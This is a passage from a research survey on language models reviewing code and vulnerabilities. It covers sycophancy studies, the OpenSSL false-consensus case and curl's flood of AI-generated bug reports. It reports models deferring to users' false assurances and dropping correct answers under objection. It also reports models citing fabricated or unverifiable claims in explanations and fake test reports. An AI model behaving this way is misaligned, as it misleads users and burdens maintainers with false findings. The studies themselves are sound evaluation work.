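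| Separate check, refuted claims shown | qwen-plus, final test set | 78% → 84% | 15 / 7 |

When the researchers repeated the rewording test on new functions, the gain shrank to 7 points and was not significant, although rewording had first looked like the best fix. The separate check still worked for deepseek-chat in a test whose hypothesis they had fixed beforehand, and it did no harm when the notes were true. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant, and with true notes the share of flaws the model found fell by 5 points, also not significantly. Listing the refuted claims as contradicted by the code worked better than hiding them. Printing the cited line next to each claim did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the claim.

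### A user who says the code is clean

Users may also state their own opinions in a conversation. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) tested two small open models from 2024 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 Coder (7 billion). They judged 175 pieces of code for each of four smells, such as overlong methods. About 18% of the code had the smell.

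After a neutral prompt, the researchers used three prompts to tell the models that the code was clean. Each gave a different reason: the user was completely confident, the code followed good design principles, or a static analysis tool had found nothing. The models changed between 38% and 73% of their decisions. When told that a tool had found nothing, Qwen missed every real case of two code smells.

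The highest figure, 73%, is the share of Qwen's decisions that changed, not the share that got worse, when it judged "feature envy", where a method relies too much on another class's data. Qwen answered "none" for all 175 pieces of code under each of the three prompts, so it must have flagged all 127 changed cases under the neutral prompt. If about 18% of the code had the smell, at most some 32 of those findings were real, and at least about 95 of the changes corrected false alarms. Agreeing with the user probably raised accuracy here, but the model no longer detected any feature envy.

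All three prompts also asked the model to assign the severity "none", so a model that complied may have been following an instruction instead of deferring to the user's opinion. A user who only says "I think this is fine" might have less effect.

### Asking for evidence before the verdict

Fahad and colleagues then had the model go through a checklist of observable features first and derive a severity from how many it found. The reported share of changed decisions fell to between 12.5% and 27% for three of the four smells. For the fourth, classes that only hold data, it remained at 41.5% for Llama and 46% for Qwen. Recall recovered in most cases, for example from zero to 39% for Qwen on feature envy. But Llama did about as well on overlong methods with one of the biased prompts (F1 of 0.64) as with the checklist (0.62).

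Qwen's figures also suggest that the two sets of percentages compare different things. Its precision and recall with the checklist imply that it flagged roughly a fifth of the code for feature envy, against 73% under the neutral prompt. At least half of its decisions must therefore differ between the two prompts, but the reported share is 20%. The checklist clearly made the models resist the user's claim, but it is uncertain by how much.

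The new prompt also warned the model to treat the user's statement as unverified. The study did not test the warning and the checklist separately. *Trusting the Tool* gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough, since its reworded assurances worked on one set of functions but not on the next.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. They had to answer yes or no first and justify a "no" afterwards, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. Asking for a fix also presupposes that something is wrong.

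Some recent detectors build the evidence requirement into their procedure. In *SBVUL* (2026), an agent lists candidate flaws and must then confirm each one, rule it out or mark it uncertain, using evidence it gathers with tools. A search that returns nothing does not count as evidence either way. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) compared ways of using a tool's report on access-control flaws in web applications. A model that accepted the report without checking it flagged more vulnerable code than a direct audit did, but it also flagged repaired code more than three times as often. Verifying the report distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code.

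### When the earlier verdict is the model's own

When a dialogue continues after a verdict, the earlier result is the model's own. None of the three studies showed a model its own security verdict and compared its next answer with the one it gave when the verdict was hidden. Experiments on other topics have made this kind of comparison and point to two opposing tendencies.

A model tends to keep its answer when it is given no new argument. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and then to choose again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the choice was visible and the second prompt gave no advice, the model never changed its answer. Huang and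 Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same tendency in newer models on moral questions, where an answer already in the conversation made the next one more stable than a fresh answer would have been.

Some models change their answers when the user objects. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by having the user simply assert that the answer was wrong. Unlike Yin's test of ChatGPT, it counted changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

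| Model | Right before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 14 | 11 | 166 |

These questions are general rather than about code, but they show that models newer than GPT-3.5 still give in to contradiction. The share of right answers they abandon ranges from 8% for Gemini to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

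An objection can also prompt useful work. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% after most kinds of polite objection. Depending on the objection, 84.6% to 94.1% of those recalculated replies were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Coding agents can be similarly compliant. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents repeatedly asked to improve code kept editing it after it was sound, and none declined in the first turns.

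Applying this to vulnerability detection is an inference. A first verdict of "no flaw" resembles an assurance, because it gives the model no line to inspect and implies that the work is done. If the verdict instead places a flaw at a particular line, it resembles an alarm, which the model can check in the next turn. If models treat their own verdicts as they treated the analyser's notes, a dialogue that carries the first verdict forward should correct false alarms more often than missed flaws. Tamberg and Bahsi's results with RCI after the basic prompt fit this pattern, since most of the gain came from removing false alarms. They would also fit the simpler explanation that false alarms were the easiest problem to find.

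*Trusting the Tool* contains two small tests that come closer to such a dialogue, with different results. In a pilot on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat gave a verdict and then reconsidered it after seeing the analyser's concerns. It changed seven verdicts, five of them from a correct clearance to a false alarm. In the main study, the model audited the code without notes and then reconsidered with them. It was told to keep its verdict unless a note it had confirmed in the code gave a concrete reason to change. On the development set, this raised accuracy by 5 points with true notes. With false assurances, the share of flaws it found rose by about 5 points, compared with 13 points from a separate check. Both procedures added outside notes to the model's own verdict, so neither isolates the effect of the verdict. A fresh-session review, as in Song's experiments, removes the earlier verdict, along with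 any useful reasoning that came with it.

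## Ten reviewers that confirmed an OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

A fresh session keeps a reviewer from seeing an earlier verdict, but several fresh reviewers can still make the same mistake. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes ten model agents that all confirmed a suspected flaw in OpenSSL, which a single test showed did not exist. The case comes from a 31-day search that Agarwal ran alone, looking for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the ISO C++ standard.

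### The assumption that the reviewers shared

OpenSSL is a widely used open-source encryption library that can decrypt messages in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS) format. The sender encrypts the message with a one-off key, adds filler in a fixed pattern (padding) to that key, and encrypts the result with the recipient's public key. In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a program can leak secrets if it reveals whether the padding in a tampered message is valid. Such a program is called a padding oracle.

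The ten reviewers, one of them a stronger model acting as arbiter, concluded that OpenSSL's CMS code was a padding oracle. They assumed that valid padding always means OpenSSL has recovered the real message key, but a tampered message can also happen to have valid padding, and the bytes after the padding are then a wrong key. Decryption with that key fails the message's integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid, so an attacker could not tell the two cases apart.

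A separate instance with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two used a wrong key, and OpenSSL returned identical values for both.

The paper gives two different counts of the agents that endorsed the flaw. The introduction and conclusion say more than 80, but the detailed account supports only ten. Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents in the first OpenSSL campaign, and ten of them had the job of reviewing this finding.

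The ten reviewers all reasoned from the same false premise, so the tenth verdict added almost nothing to the first. Ten matching verdicts would have been strong evidence if the reviewers had made their mistakes independently. Even with a 50% chance each of accepting a false finding, all ten would then accept it only about once in 1,000 times. Agarwal partly blames a habit of reasoning only about the text, carried over from reviewing written standards, where no other method is available. OpenSSL can be compiled and run, but none of the ten reviewers did so.

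### Reviewers told to refute the finding

After this failure, Agarwal made testing mandatory and wrote 56 rules, each based on a mistake or near miss. The final procedure has four stages. In the first two, some agents argue that the finding is real while others try to refute it.

| Stage | Reviewers | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues for the finding, two against | The opponents see only the claim, not the argument for it |
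| B | Two agents argue for, three against | One opponent sees all the notes, one only the claim, and one, a stronger model, a selective summary |
| C | A test, then a review of the severity score | The software itself, where it can run |
| D | At least one critic from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start from |

Unlike the critics in the mock court and other role-playing systems, the opponents only try to refute the finding and do not help to reach a shared verdict. At stage A, one refutation based on the code is enough to reject a finding. This protects against a single careless approval but makes it easier to reject a real flaw. If each of the two opponents wrongly refuted one real flaw in ten, independently of the other, stage A would reject 19% of the real flaws.

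The critic at stage D comes from a different model family because models trained in similar ways may share mistakes. In the campaign on libfuse, a library for building file systems, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs the agents had missed. Across all campaigns, the outside critics rejected about five findings that had survived the earlier stages.

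Of the four stages, only the test provides outside evidence. Agarwal sent no security finding to maintainers without a test, although a finding with a strong argument but no test could go on to stage D with a warning. For errors in the C++ standard there was nothing to run, so Agarwal relied on differences between compilers or on acceptance by the standards committee.

A test can also be wrong. A test program for wolfSSL, another encryption library, seemed to confirm that the library leaked a secret value, but the program had detected a value it had computed itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour, not the test's own by-products. GPT-3.5's "test reports" had a similar fault, except that in the wolfSSL case a real program ran.

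### How many findings the procedure rejected

The procedure rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates (79%). Agarwal used the finished procedure throughout the campaigns on wolfSSL and lcms2, a colour-management library, where it rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

These figures measure how many candidates were rejected, not whether the rejections were correct. A reviewer that rejected four findings in five at random would score about the same. Agarwal also assigned the rejections to stages afterwards, and the stage figures are not quite consistent. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and stage B about 42% of the rest, which accounts for 134 of the 135 rejections. That leaves almost none for the test and the outside critics, although Agarwal credits the critics alone with about five.

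Acceptance by outside maintainers is better evidence. About 36 of the 171 candidates survived. The paper's separate total of "36+" outcomes includes errors in the C++ standard and in compilers. Its security outcomes are four CVE numbers, eight merged fixes without a CVE number, and at least one compliance problem still under private disclosure. Maintainers had accepted at least 12 of the roughly 36 survivors when the paper appeared, and others may have been pending. If Agarwal had submitted all 171 candidates and maintainers had accepted the same 12, the acceptance rate would have been 7% instead of 33%.

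The reviewers also lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases that Agarwal measured, which fits the feedback from maintainers that Galea Curmi and Wilde reported.

### A real flaw that the reviewers rejected

In the lcms2 campaign the reviewers made the opposite mistake. They unanimously rejected an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it, and advised against reporting it, on the grounds that no attacker could plausibly deliver the input needed to cause it. Agarwal overruled them and told another agent to look for a practical way to reach the flaw. That agent found one, and the flaw became CVE-2026-41254.

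Correctly dismissing a reported flaw is harder than confirming one, as Li, Zhou and colleagues noted. The lcms2 reviewers had ruled out only the inputs they considered. More reviewers with the same instruction might well have repeated the error, whereas an agent with the opposite instruction had a reason to keep searching.

On wolfSSL, three agents read the same passage of a specification and all got a key's byte order wrong. A stronger model with a fresh context noticed the error. In the C++ campaign, several agents from the same model family confirmed a defect that was a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a list of changes between drafts. The review procedure caught that mistake too.

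Agarwal concludes that unanimity alone should not raise confidence, whether the reviewers confirm a flaw or reject it. The cases show that unanimous reviewers can be wrong, but not how often, because Agarwal did not count the unanimous verdicts that were right. Agreement may still be useful evidence in ordinary cases.

### One operator and a changing procedure

Agarwal describes the paper as a field study. One person with security expertise chose the targets, ran the agents and classified the results, and nobody has repeated the work independently. The procedure changed throughout the study, and both the discovery of the libfuse flaws and the failure on OpenSSL came before its final version.

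Comparisons between campaigns are hard to interpret. The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents and produced no CVEs, while the libfuse campaign used about 15 and produced two. But OpenSSL is among the most heavily examined libraries in the world, and libfuse, which is less examined, may have had more flaws left to find. The second OpenSSL campaign produced CVE-2026-34183, but its search agents also had better starting material, including relevant specifications, so the result cannot be attributed to the stricter review alone.

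Agarwal did not remove any part of the procedure to see what it contributed. The OpenSSL case is good evidence for testing, because a test caught an error that ten reviewers had missed. It is weaker evidence for the other parts, and according to Agarwal's introduction, adversarial reviewers were among those that had endorsed the false flaw. The case for hiding the argument from the opponents rests partly on Song's first result for fresh sessions, which Song has since weakened.

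Recall is unknown because nobody had a list of the real flaws in the seven targets or systematically re-examined the rejected candidates. Once the agents reject a finding, only the human operator can bring it back, as happened with lcms2. Agarwal suggests adding an agent that argues again for unanimously rejected findings but has not tested the idea. The whole search cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting the operator's time.

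### Correct verdicts with flawed reasoning

A reviewer that reads an explanation can also make the mistake of approving a correct verdict whose reasons are false. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) studied such cases at Carnegie Mellon University in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*. Two security experts first read explanations that four recent models wrote for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The flaw in each pair was a use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already released. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable 46% to 60% of the time, but named the correct flaw type in at most 16% of the vulnerable functions.

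Between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims about code that the model could not see. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as an earlier CVE, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The published table does not support so broad a claim, because the other three models hardly ever cited outside knowledge and the table does not separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

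The researchers then built VERA, which requires the model to fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record lists the variables involved, the path the program takes, the verdict, and each operation that allocates, uses or releases memory. Ordinary software checks most of the record for internal contradictions and against the source code. A language model checks only for unsupported assumptions and for missed cases where two names refer to the same memory.

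Six models filled in records for about 1,650 functions, covering five types of memory and resource flaws. The mechanical checks found errors about as often in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained an error about a change in the state of memory. In 64% of the records with correct verdicts and 59% of those with incorrect ones, the verdict did not follow properly from the model's own steps.

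Hu, Ahir and colleagues also had three language models judge free-form explanations. In 86.8% of the cases where VERA found a mechanical error, these judges found none. In one case, a model's analysis showed a pointer set to null and used in the next step, but reported no null-pointer problem. The judge approved the analysis and praised its pointer tracing.

The 87% figure probably overstates how much the judges overlooked. The judges read free-form explanations, but VERA checked separate records that the models wrote about the same functions, so an error in a record may not have appeared in the explanation. The paper's figures for agreement between VERA and the judges also imply a share of at most 59% to 78%, depending on the judge. The judges were GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, which are older than several of the models they judged.

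More detailed instructions did not make the judges reliable. When the researchers told the judges which eight types of error to look for, they reported missing steps in 76% to 97% of the explanations, while VERA found them in 26% of the records.

The researchers suggest that security analysts could use VERA to filter out hallucinated reports, but their results give little support for this. If records with correct verdicts contain errors as often as records with incorrect ones, discarding every record with an error will remove real findings at about the same rate as false alarms. The agreement figures also imply that VERA found an error in at least 91% of all records, so the filter would keep at most 9%. Some of the errors may come from the form, since a model can understand a flaw and still fill in a long record inconsistently. VERA seems more useful for showing a developer which step of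 an explanation to distrust.

VERA is also weakest on the kind of error behind the OpenSSL case, an assumption that the code does not support. When the researchers planted such errors in records, VERA found 20% to 55% of them using GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 for this check. With Mistral Large it found at least 90%, but it also raised more false alarms in some groups.

The study adds to the evidence that models can agree and still be wrong. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, about one safe function in seven, and missed the same 37 vulnerable ones. The models came from six different developers, so using reviewers from different families reduces the risk of a shared mistake but does not eliminate it.

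### What false reports cost maintainers

The best-documented case of false reports burdening a small open-source team is curl, a data-transfer tool and library that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid more than $100,000 in rewards for reports of security flaws and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities.

Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the rewards in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports had described real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg wrote that disproving invented flaws sometimes took a long time and seriously hurt the team's morale. Besides language models, he blamed people who exaggerated small problems, and he suspected that the money attracted bad reports. Comparable projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Node.js, did not see a rise in reports like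 curl's.

The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, and the project moved its reports from HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). By late April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported that invented flaws were no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, although nearly every report now involved AI.

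Ending the rewards may have helped, but it was probably not the main cause. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same change. Better models and more testing by the people who send reports are likelier explanations. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg writes that reports now often include a good reproducer, a program that triggers the problem. If a report lacks one, the maintainers have to write it themselves, according to the project's advice to reporters.

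The reports curl received in 2026 were better, but they did not reduce the team's work because they arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. Suppose curl received 100 reports in some period of 2025, at most 5 of them real vulnerabilities. In the same period of 2026 it would receive 200, about 30 of them real. The team would have to reject about 170 reports, up from at least 95, although many of the 170 would describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. By May 2026, the project was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg worried about the health of the team.

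Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess them. *Scrutinize our assessments* describes the process. Stenberg accepts that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix reaches users, but saw no other way to cope with the load.

A finding that a model labels as confirmed may not be a vulnerability. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers and one was an ordinary bug. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner claimed 45 vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 5 were real, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs and 1 was completely wrong. Compulsory testing would not remove most of these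 errors, because a test can show that a program behaves as described but not that the behaviour endangers anyone. In September, however, the scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, and the report included a complete reproducer.

HackerOne's figures show a similar rise in volume across many more projects. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, with the valid share steady at about 25%. Rice, a co-founder of HackerOne, takes the steady share as a sign that the reports are not mostly noise. But at those rates, submissions that were not valid also grew, from about 20,000 to about 35,000 a month. Organisations fixed only 19% more vulnerabilities than a year before. HackerOne sells a service for checking reports, so it has an interest in describing the problem this way.

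The company also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, from 27 March 2026. Agarwal attributes the pause to too many AI-assisted reports to sort through. In its notice, HackerOne instead emphasises the balance between the number of findings and projects' capacity to fix them. Node.js, which relied on the fund, then paused its own rewards, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

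False reports are still a problem in some places. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

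## Why models often fail to correct their own answers

Studies of vulnerability detection make it hard to tell why repeated review fails, because their labels are often doubtful and the evidence may lie outside the code the model sees. Other researchers have tested the same methods on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and small programming tasks, where they can check nearly every answer.

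### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported gains from self-refinement, and Kim, Baldi and McAleer reported gains from RCI with a loop that stopped once the answer was right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed that signal and had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, without knowing whether any answer was right.

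| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when the answer is right | Two rounds, no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the known answers, self-correction lowered accuracy in every test where it had previously helped. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

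Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make refinement look useful. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model has to write a text that uses a given set of concepts, and the feedback prompt described this task more fully than the first prompt did. When they reran the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refinement lowered that to 75.1. Tamberg and Bahsi saw something similar on the Juliet files, where RCI added little after a detailed opening prompt.

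In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) blamed the losses on two features of this set-up. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1, which makes answers more random, and had told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which hints that there are some. Liu and colleagues used temperature 0 and asked the model to verify whether its answer was the most appropriate one. The table shows how many of 1,221 common-sense questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

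| First answer | Order within the review | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | Decision, then reasons | 927 | 928 |
| With reasoning | Reasons, then decision | 927 | 934 |
| Without reasoning | Decision, then reasons | 920 | 913 |
| Without reasoning | Reasons, then decision | 920 | 927 |

No version of the review changed the total by more than seven questions. The review worked better when the model gave its reasons before its decision. In the last row, the review only raised GPT-3.5's score to what the model got by reasoning in its first answer.

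Temperature and wording can't explain all of the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0 with several review prompts. After one round with a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on mathematics, a difference of one question in 200, and from 84.0% to 81.5% on common sense. Llama 2's common-sense score fell from 64.0% to 24.0%. With neutral wording, both teams measured an effect close to zero for the OpenAI models but described it in opposite ways.

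### Requests for explanations and fixes

Prompt wording had a much larger effect when models judged code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* uses pairs of correct and buggy programs, and reports how often models rejected the correct ones and accepted the buggy ones. The researchers asked each model whether a program met its specification, and requested a bare yes or no, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program. These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks.

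| Model | Request | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation | 58.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
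| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

With the fullest request, GPT-4o caught 4 more buggy programs and raised 77 more false alarms. The other two models changed in the same direction, but much less. Gemini rejected slightly fewer correct programs when asked only for an explanation.

The size of GPT-4o's change probably belongs to its time, since Farrag found a much smaller effect in newer models.

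### Doubt that does not become correction

A reviewer has to notice that an answer is wrong and then replace it with a right one. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) measured these steps separately in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. Five models answered 709 mathematics questions by choosing which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer. Each model then saw the question again with its earlier choice, which it could keep or change.

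The models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could partly tell which answers were wrong. Even so, accuracy did not rise. Over ten runs, GPT-4o's average fell from 80.1% to 79.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.9% to 80.7%.

Part of the reason is that the models start with many more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o started with about four right answers for every wrong one, and a random change to a wrong answer had only a one in three chance of correcting it. At that rate, the model must change wrong answers more than 12 times as often as right ones to improve its accuracy. The threshold is about 15 times for Claude and 55 for DeepSeek-R1, which started at 94.8% accuracy. Changing wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones is therefore too little for some models and barely enough for others.

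Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct answer. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the remaining options would correct 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | First answer right | After its own review | After being told right or wrong | Wrong answers repaired when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 17.1% |
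| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 37.2% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing at repairing its errors. Mistral Large and Llama repaired half as many errors as guessing would, often keeping the wrong answer or switching to another wrong one. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 (41.3%) beat chance. Much of the benefit came from the signal that an answer was right, because all five models kept at least 97% of those answers.

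As a further control, each model answered the questions again without seeing its first choice. On mathematics, no model did significantly better by reviewing its answer than by answering afresh, and Claude did worse (80.9% against 82.9%). On questions about the timing of events, however, Claude did better after review (54.8% against 53.0%). This gain is statistically significant, although Tao and colleagues write that they observed no such gain.

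Their explanation is that a model rereading its own answer receives no new information about the right one, so it can only generate another answer of similar quality. This is too strong as a general rule, because working through a calculation adds no outside information either, but it often leads to the right result. The experiment gave the model little chance to work through the problem, because it had to give its new answer first and then a comment of one or two sentences, the order that helped least in Liu and colleagues' test.

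Newer models also did worse on the second pass, with GPT-5-mini dropping by 0.4 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 1.1. Human annotators on the same questions improved from 83% to 88% on average, so a second review could improve the answers.

### Mistakes in the model's own words

Another explanation is that models overlook mistakes because the mistakes are their own. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. The 14 open models tested, which do not write out long reasoning before they answer, reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the mistake was in their own reply.

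Some of the planted mistakes were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contain corrections reduced it by 76%. Tsui attributes the gap to ordinary training examples, which almost never show someone making a mistake and then correcting it.

The effect was much smaller for mistakes the models had actually made. When Tsui presented these as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may be mistakes that the models would not recognise in anyone's work.

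Tsui's main test also differs from a review because nobody asked the model to check its reply. Tao and colleagues did ask, and their prompt described the earlier answer as another annotator's even when the model had written it, but accuracy did not rise. Changing an answer's apparent author is therefore unlikely to do much by itself. This agrees with Song, who found a small and uncertain advantage for reviewing in a fresh session.

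### Mistakes that models share

A second model could supply the right answer if it made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option. On a public leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rates were 42% and 13%.

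Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key also raise this agreement, since two models may both choose a correct answer that the key marks wrong. These effects don't as easily explain why more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so switching to another company's model removes only a small part of the overlap.

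Shared errors also limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

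These figures don't transfer directly to yes/no verdicts on code, because two wrong verdicts on the same function are always identical. The relevant measure for such verdicts is how often models are wrong about the same function, as the six models in the VERA study often were.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. The same could happen when researchers rely on a model to decide which security findings are real.

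### Repair loops with and without tests

Running the program provides evidence that does not depend on any model's judgement. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) used this evidence to check repairs to a course-management website that ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python versions. In each round, a model reported a flaw and wrote a patch. Cheng then ran functional tests to check that the site still worked and exploit tests to check whether a known attack still succeeded. A repair counted only if it passed both sets of tests. Otherwise, the model tried again, up to four rounds in all.

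| What the model had to repair | Cases | Secure and working after one round | After up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project (ChatGPT-5) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One requirement (ChatGPT-5) | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Single file (ChatGPT-5) | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Single file (GLM-5) | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The functional tests mattered as much as the exploit tests, since for three of the six requirements that failed the first round, the patch had blocked the attack but broken something else. The result for whole projects is weaker than it looks, because Cheng counted the attack on the Python project as blocked even though the exploit tests ended in errors.

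Because the loop stops when the tests pass, no later round can spoil a successful repair. The known answers played the same role in RCI, but a developer can have tests in practice. The exploit tests are harder to obtain, since somebody must already know the flaw to write one. Cheng also did not compare the loop with four independent attempts, so some of the gain may come from having more tries.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed security checks. They asked for ten successive revisions of each piece, feeding every version into the next request without giving the model test results. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. That percentage must be relative to an early revision, since the original code had no known flaws.

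The figure combines four kinds of request, only one of which was about security, so the experiment is mainly evidence about repeated editing. Requests for new features led to 158 of the 387 flaws, requests for speed to 124, requests simply to make the code better to 67, and requests to improve security to 38, of which 7 were critical. In one case, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round when asked to make the code faster.

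Even so, security requests introduced flaws into clean code. GPT-4o often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, or added layers of protection that did not work together. With no flaws to remove, a round could only leave the code as it was or make it worse. Cheng's programs all started with flaws, and the models were newer, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of testing.

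### Comparisons at equal cost

Researchers usually compare a review procedure with a single answer, which takes less computation. Huang and colleagues showed how much this choice of comparison can matter by testing a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 against a majority vote over independent answers on school mathematics.

| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | – |
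| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate was more than six percentage points more accurate than a single answer. However, it was less accurate than a vote over the same number of answers, by two points after one round and five after two. The second round of debate required three more answers but did not improve accuracy.

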